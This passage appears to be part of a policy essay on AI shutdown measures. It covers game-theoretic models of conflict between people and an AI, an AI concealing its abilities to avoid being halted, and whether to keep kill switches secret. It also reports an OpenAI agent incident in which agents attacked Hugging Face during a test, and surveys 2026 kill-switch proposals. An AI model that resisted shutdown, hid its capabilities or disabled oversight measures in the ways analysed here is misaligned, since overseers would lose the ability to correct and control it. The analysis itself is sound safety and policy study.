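Suppose people need 20 percent of all resources, the AI would lose 10 percent of its output without their help, and people could destroy another 15 percent in a conflict. The two losses add up to 25 percent, which is more than people need, so an acceptable bargain may exist. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can still do only the same amount of damage, that damage falls to 1.5 percent of its output. The total is then 11.5 percent, which is less than the 20 percent people need. Growth might also reduce the share people need, but Mohseni doubts it can do so indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

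The disagreement is partly about timing. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, though they think human work may stay valuable to AIs long after AIs pass that level. Mohseni accepts that people may still add something, but replies that their contribution must be worth more than what they need.

Both models mostly treat AI as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption for identical copies that share a goal and can coordinate. But most of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping one group of agents might not provoke the others, or the others might not find out.

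### How a secret advantage can prevent a settlement

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of why wars happen. War destroys some of the resources the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some way of dividing them to fighting. If a side wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, that side can expect a share of *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side can expect 0.4 of the original resources. Any deal that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

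Bargaining fails when the two sides disagree enough about who would win, and a secret shutdown measure can create that disagreement. Suppose people hold one that raises their chance of winning to 80 percent, while the AI still believes the odds are even. People now expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a conflict, and the AI expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Together they expect 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

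If people revealed the measure and the AI believed them, it would lower its expectation to 0.16, and a deal would become possible again. But the AI might then find a way to disable the measure, which would return the odds to even. It is therefore hard for people to use the measure both as a surprise and as a bargaining threat.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreement about the odds even without a secret. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, AI abilities are hard to measure, and each side has an incentive to bluff. The balance of power may also shift quickly. If people expect the AI to be much stronger next year, they have reason to act now, and an AI that anticipates this has reason to act sooner. An agreement about an off-switch is especially difficult because accepting the switch weakens the AI, which leaves it less able to hold people to what they promised in return.

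An AI that is not ready to fight can conceal how capable it is. Mohseni considers an AI that people would halt if they knew its true ability. It will hide that ability if:

cost of hiding < (1 − chance that a test detects the concealment) × value of continuing

If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests detect concealment 30 percent of the time, it will hide its capabilities as long as the disadvantage of doing so is less than 70. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common, since people would otherwise halt even those that appeared weak. It also applies to well-meaning AIs that value continuing their work. Concealment would therefore not prove bad intentions, and an operator who triggered a fallback because of it might attack a system that meant no harm. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

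### What Iran did after Stuxnet

These models can show when a target of sabotage would gain from retaliating, but not how often targets actually do. In one historical case, US officials blamed Iran for several cyberattacks in the years after the discovery of Stuxnet.

In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased the data on three-quarters of the corporate computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and replaced it with an image of a burning American flag, according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The Washington Institute, a policy research group, puts the number of computers at more than 30,000. It suggests that an insider may have helped the attackers, which might explain why they retaliated against a Saudi company for American actions.

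That September, a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters flooded American banks' websites with traffic. INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, counts 176 days of attacks on 46 financial institutions in the campaign, known as Operation Ababil. According to The Conversation's *Following the developing Iranian cyberthreat*, the United States indicted seven Iranian hackers in 2016 for carrying out the attacks on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Losses reportedly came to tens of millions of dollars.

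Sources disagree about the motive. INSS describes the bank attacks as "apparently in response" to Stuxnet. Recorded Future's *Iran's Hacker Hierarchy Exposed* relies on a source who said Iran's government ordered them in response to financial sanctions. The Cipher Brief's *Tehran's Path into Cyber Warfare* links Shamoon to the sanctions of November 2011 and to sabotage software that struck Iran's own oil industry in April 2012.

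The dates leave Iran's motive unclear. A timeline by Anderson and Sadjadpour for the Carnegie Endowment puts the first bank attacks in September 2012, after the oil-industry sabotage and the *New York Times* report on the American and Israeli operation behind Stuxnet. FDD (2018), a Washington research institute, dates the start of the campaign to December 2011, which would be before both of those events and only a month after the sanctions. Iran may also have had several motives at once.

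It is also not always certain who carried out such attacks. The bank attackers used the name of a front group, which made it easier for Iran to deny involvement. When Shamoon reappeared in later attacks, the security firm CrowdStrike publicly blamed Iran, but Federal Times' *Iran's cyber strategy* called generic technical evidence of this kind "far from conclusive".

If these attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet, the retaliation came about two years after the worm was discovered and hit an oil company and commercial banks instead of the agencies that built it. Retaliation by an AI may likewise hurt people other than those who decided to sabotage it, and a week without retaliation after a failed attempt would be weak evidence that none was coming.

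The case is a weak guide to AI behaviour. Iran's government and most of its resources survived the sabotage, but an AI might not survive so intact. Iran also seems to have responded to insults. According to the Washington Institute, it attacked the casino company Las Vegas Sands after the company's owner called for a nuclear strike on the country. Neither game includes such a motive for an AI, though a model that learned from human writing might imitate this kind of retaliation.

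### Sabotage as a threat between states

Governments might also use the threat of sabotage to restrain each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state races to build an AI far more capable than people, it could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger them that way. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. If every state knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from trying to build such an AI.

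Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They believe that states already face these threats from each other because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and keep advanced chips away from groups that might not respond rationally to threats.

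The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run can fail for many reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues note helps saboteurs hide. A state whose run had failed might not realise it had been attacked, and so learn nothing from the attack, or it might blame a rival for its own mistake. The threat must be well known to deter anyone, but covert sabotage works best when nobody recognises it.

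The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more pessimistic about the rivalry between states. It argues that they hide their strength and cannot trust each other to keep agreements, and that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them builds such an AI. Stuxnet and other industrial sabotage had limited results, which also raises doubts about how easily states could carry out their threats.

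Even if the proposal works between states, it may not work on an AI. A government that gives up a dangerous project keeps its cities, its economy and its hold on power, so it has good reason to back down. For an AI that resists shutdown, backing down would mean being shut down, so threatening to switch it off gives it no reason to comply. To deter it, people would have to leave it something to lose, such as continued operation under tighter limits or the preservation of its weights, and it would have to believe the offer.

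### Whether people should deceive an AI

Some developers have begun to make commitments of this kind. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which reduces what a model loses when it is withdrawn. Anthropic and OpenAI also both say publicly that they deceive models in some situations. In the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude but has to weigh this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios. OpenAI has announced deception-based tripwires for its agents.

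A hidden shutdown measure is harder to justify as a test, because people might keep it for years and use it on a system doing real work. Some people see this secrecy as ordinary prudence. A bank does not warn an employee it suspects of theft that auditors are coming, and few people would call that a betrayal. An AI that learns about a measure may disable it, and the people it endangers have a stronger claim to protection than the AI has to an explanation. Mohseni's advice that people should preserve their ability to impose costs on AI partly supports this view. It is a reason to have a fallback, but a cost the AI does not know about cannot influence its decisions in advance.

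Opponents of deception worry that it would make a developer's promises less credible. If a developer tells a model that it has no hidden off-switch and the model finds one, the model has reason to doubt everything else the developer has promised, including the preservation of its weights. An explanation was enough to end resistance in the maths test, but is unlikely to work on a model that has learned not to believe its developer.

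People may also have duties to the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein say philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally for their own sake. Some think having experiences is enough, while others also require the ability to feel pain or pleasure. Nobody knows whether any AI meets either standard, and Salib and Goldstein prefer to base legal rights on how AIs behave. If an AI did matter morally, lying to it might wrong it even if the lie did no further harm. This would not rule out all deception, since most people accept that police may lie to a hostage-taker. The objection would be stronger if the AI had done nothing wrong, and sabotage installed in advance is hidden from cooperative systems as well as dangerous ones.

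Much of the dispute depends on whether the developer stays silent about its emergency measures or lies about them. A developer could truthfully tell its models that it keeps such measures and will not describe them. A model that later discovered one would have no new reason to think the developer dishonest. The admission might prompt the model to take general precautions, but saying nothing might not prevent them, since OpenAI's agents guarded against a scoring check that did not exist. A denial would probably hide little more from a capable model, and it would harm the developer much more if the model found out.

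## Why fallbacks are planned in advance, and whether to keep them secret

People only need to decide what to tell an AI about emergency measures if they have prepared some. Exercises and studies since 2025 suggest that governments have prepared few.

### A rehearsed crisis

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, an exercise they ran four times at RAND with different participants, starting in spring 2025. The participants played the US president's senior national security advisers, who had to work out what a crisis meant for the country, discuss options and recommend a response.

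In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, but have not communicated with anyone.

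The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be very hard for the United States to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

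Covert sabotage would make this problem worse by adding unexplained failures to the crisis. Suppose a company secretly disables its AI and disguises the shutdown as a power fault. Officials elsewhere would see one more data centre go down and might mistake the outage for another attack. To prevent that, the company would have to tell them, possibly over channels that the AI could read.

The participants had no way to switch off the dangerous machines without switching off everything. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that had made them, some of which were abroad. Some thought the off-switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. The participants also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a prepared channel to China. Their ideas for attacking the agents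 ranged from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the study, thinks may be unworkable. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

The role-play can show what experienced people find missing when they have two hours and no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The exercise did not test whether their measures would work, because the second half followed a script and the AI did not react to their decisions. The designers had also decided that the agents would spread worldwide, so the participants' pessimism partly reflects the scenario. The finding about blame is more reliable because it came up in all four runs and depends more on international politics than on what an AI can do.

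### Three approaches to preparation

In their July 2025 report, Somani and colleagues focus on noticing a loss of control and recognising it as an emergency. They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. OpenAI's experience a year later supports this focus, because its staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue.

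Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, wrote what they call a playbook for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They rank incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop:

- A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
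- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

OpenAI's July incident was probably a deviation on this scale.

Stix and colleagues think researchers understand too little about models' abilities and inclinations to base a plan on them. They would instead limit where a model works, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do with them. A cargo-booking agent, for example, might have access to booking accounts but not to the servers it runs on. They expect commercial pressure to erode such limits until some AIs have enough access to cause a serious loss of control. People would then depend on monitoring, technical constraints and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

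*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses more on what to switch off. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, it recommends "circuit breakers", automatic stops that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an AI that deliberately undermines control, people would instead escalate step by step, getting approval from higher authorities each time. They would keep each restriction in place until they confirmed that the threat was gone.

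The steps run from isolating a single system to shutting down a country's power and production, which could cut off medicine, food and water for a great many people. A false alarm at that level would itself be a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher generally opposes making the final step automatic.

Limiting permissions is probably the cheapest of the three approaches, and it would reduce the number of emergencies, but each limit makes agents less useful to the companies that buy them. Escalation is more expensive and requires legal powers. The Brown University study found that American electricity law does not clearly provide these powers. The playbook and Gruetzemacher's framework are based on reviews of earlier work and on reasoning, so nobody yet knows how well either would work in a real incident. None of the main recommendations requires hiding a measure from the AI.

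### What people cannot arrange in time

An AI may be easiest to stop soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system already acts independently but still relies on machines that people can identify. Anything people have to arrange during that period leaves them less time to stop the system.

Suppose the shipping company's agent starts blocking shutdown on a Saturday night, in a data centre the company rents. The engineers need to reach someone there with the authority to cut the power, and prove that they are the customer and not the AI imitating the customer. They may also need a court order, or someone's agreement to take the building's other tenants offline. The company could have settled most of this in advance, but that night each step might take hours, and the agent could be reading the engineers' messages.

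Rehearsals also reveal trivial faults. A shutdown might fail because a password has expired or because the only engineer who understood the procedure has left. A rehearsal lets the company fix these problems before it needs to shut the AI down.

Most of this preparation works even if the AI knows about it. For example, a contract with the data centre is still binding if the AI has read it. The AI might respond by copying itself elsewhere, but it might do that even if it didn't know about the preparation.

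### The shelf life of a secret

A secret measure has to stay secret for as long as people might need it, so preparing it early has a cost. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of being discovered in any given year, independently of other years. The chance that it is still hidden is then:

- after five years: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59
- after ten years: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Discovery becomes more likely than not after about six and a half years. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the real rate would probably rise as models improved.

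The developer could install a new measure every two years, so that the current one always had at least an 81 percent chance of still being secret. But each installation is another change to the system that the AI might notice. If it found even one old measure, it would have reason to look for the next.

Testing involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an untested measure has a 50 percent chance of working. Yearly tests raise this to 90 percent, but they also raise the yearly risk of discovery from 10 to 15 percent. If a measure is useless once the AI discovers it, the chance that it is still hidden and also works is:

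| | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30 | 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 |
| Tested every year | 0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40 | 0.20 × 0.9 ≈ 0.18 |

Testing the hidden measure is clearly worthwhile over five years but makes almost no difference over ten. At five years, an equally reliable open emergency stop would do as well as the tested hidden measure even if the AI had a 56 percent chance of having found a way around the open stop. At ten years, that chance could be as high as 80 percent. With these numbers, the case for secrecy weakens the longer people expect to wait.

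A measure can also go off by accident, as the Triton software did in Saudi Arabia. If an automatic trigger has a one in 10,000 chance of misfiring on any day, the chance of at least one misfire in ten years is about 31 percent. If each misfire exposed the measure, its chance of staying secret for ten years would fall from 35 to 24 percent. A disclosed stop that misfired would cause the same outage, but people could reset it and keep relying on it. Staff who had never heard of a hidden measure might mistake it for an attacker's work and remove it.

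### When revealing a capability helps

Armed forces also have to decide whether to keep their capabilities secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied military capabilities that work best when a rival does not know about them. Revealing one can deter the rival, but it gives the rival a chance to develop a countermeasure.

Green and Long argue that a state loses little by revealing a capability that its rival cannot counter or that the state could replace, but has much more reason to hide one that is unique and easy to counter. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union see that the US Navy could threaten Soviet missile submarines, but hid its work on disrupting Soviet military communications.

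A simple calculation shows how this could apply to an AI. Suppose the AI values successful resistance at 100, and a failed attempt would leave it 50 worse off than complying. If its chance of success is *p*, it gains from resisting when:

100*p* > 50(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3

Suppose an AI resists shutdown only if it puts its chance of success above one third. It currently puts that chance at 50 percent, and people have a measure that would cut it to 20 percent. If they keep the measure secret, the AI resists, and they have to rely on the measure working. If the AI knows about the measure, it complies unless it can adapt enough to bring its chance back above one third. Like any threat, disclosing the measure deters the AI only if complying lets it keep something it could lose by resisting.

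Green and Long's reasoning implies that people should be most willing to reveal measures that an AI cannot easily remove. If guards can cut the power to a data centre by hand, an AI running there can do little about it except leave. A hidden software switch or a trained-in response to a trigger is much easier to counter, because an AI that knows about it might delete or avoid it. Such measures most need to be kept secret, and they also lose the most value if the secret leaks.

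Gruetzemacher favours controls based on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more capable system could not get around. Examples include an emergency power switch that only a person can operate, and machines that reject commands without a valid cryptographic key. People could disclose these controls without weakening them much. Gruetzemacher also expects strong, credible containment to deter an AI by making it less certain that it could take control. This is plausible for an AI that plans carefully, but one that overestimated its abilities might resist anyway, and no experiment has tested the idea.

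The military comparison has a limit. A state can reveal a weapon to one rival in private and watch how it responds, but what a developer tells one model may reach many others, including models the developer cannot observe.

### Leaks, thieves and insiders

Models are trained on large collections of text, so a published emergency plan may end up in a later model's weights, and the model could then draw on it without searching for it. A developer can filter its own training data, but not its competitors'. The filter would also have to catch news stories, court filings and online discussions that describe the plan in other words.

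Even partial information can change a model's behavior, as it did when OpenAI's agents read a paper about their test. The general idea of a hidden tripwire has been in print at least since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so people can hope to hide only the details of a particular measure.

Secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect. If only three people know about a switch and one of them uses it for revenge or profit, the staff who deal with the outage may not realise that a switch was involved. A thief who gained access to the switch could also shut down services that hospitals or banks rely on, or threaten to. If the switch isn't secret, the company can name the people allowed to use it, require two of them to act together and log each use. It could do the same for a secret switch, but each additional person or record makes the secret harder to keep.

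A compromise is to announce that a shutdown switch exists and test it openly, while keeping its passwords, its exact location and the timing of any use confidential. Cryptographers follow a similar rule. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule works less well for a switch, because an AI may be able to bypass it without the password.

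### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main government proposals concern declared stops of this kind. One of the most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. congressional bill by Representative Ted Lieu. The draft of 13 July 2026 applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions every year.

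These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The secretary would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary could order a company to act after determining that such an incident had occurred. The draft defines four kinds:

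- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which includes an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so a $20 million daily penalty would be severe. For a company earning $7.3 billion a year, the penalty would roughly equal a day's revenue.

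The draft sets the kind of thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing, but it would not have solved the problem in RAND's exercise. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles exceed the draft's threshold of ten, but in the first half of the exercise nobody knows that an AI is responsible or which company to order to stop it. The draft also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack while taking a test, but Hugging Face was not part of the test.

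An order under the draft would be hard to keep secret, because the company would have to notify the AI's operators and users as soon as practicable, as far as it could. An agent that handles its users' email might therefore read about its own shutdown, if it was still running. Technical details could stay confidential, because the draft protects non-public information from disclosure when companies give it to the government. The draft also requires companies to preserve the AI's weights, so the AI would have less to lose by complying.

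Lieu introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to the U.S. Congress record, which lists no later version. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a kill switch. In the order, Newsom asked experts to consider the idea, according to *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026), but he did not require companies to build one. He named four of the experts five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts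 to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models and accept independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Outside testers could not verify a shutdown procedure without learning how it works, so this approach favours openness over secrecy. These are still recommendations, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027.

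In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed letting the state switch off an AI model in an emergency. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, calls this a "last-resort power". The government opposed the proposal in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Parliament can still debate the legislation, but it is unlikely to pass without government support.

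The government's objection is persuasive for an AI that runs abroad, because blocking access in Britain would not shut it down. The objection is weaker for an AI that runs in a British data centre or that British hospitals and banks have connected to their systems. A block could at least stop a connected AI from acting through those connections, although the organisations would lose the service. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports another response to the proposal, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

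Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a different conclusion from the government's. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt an AI's deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, so it wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety as well as new laws at home.
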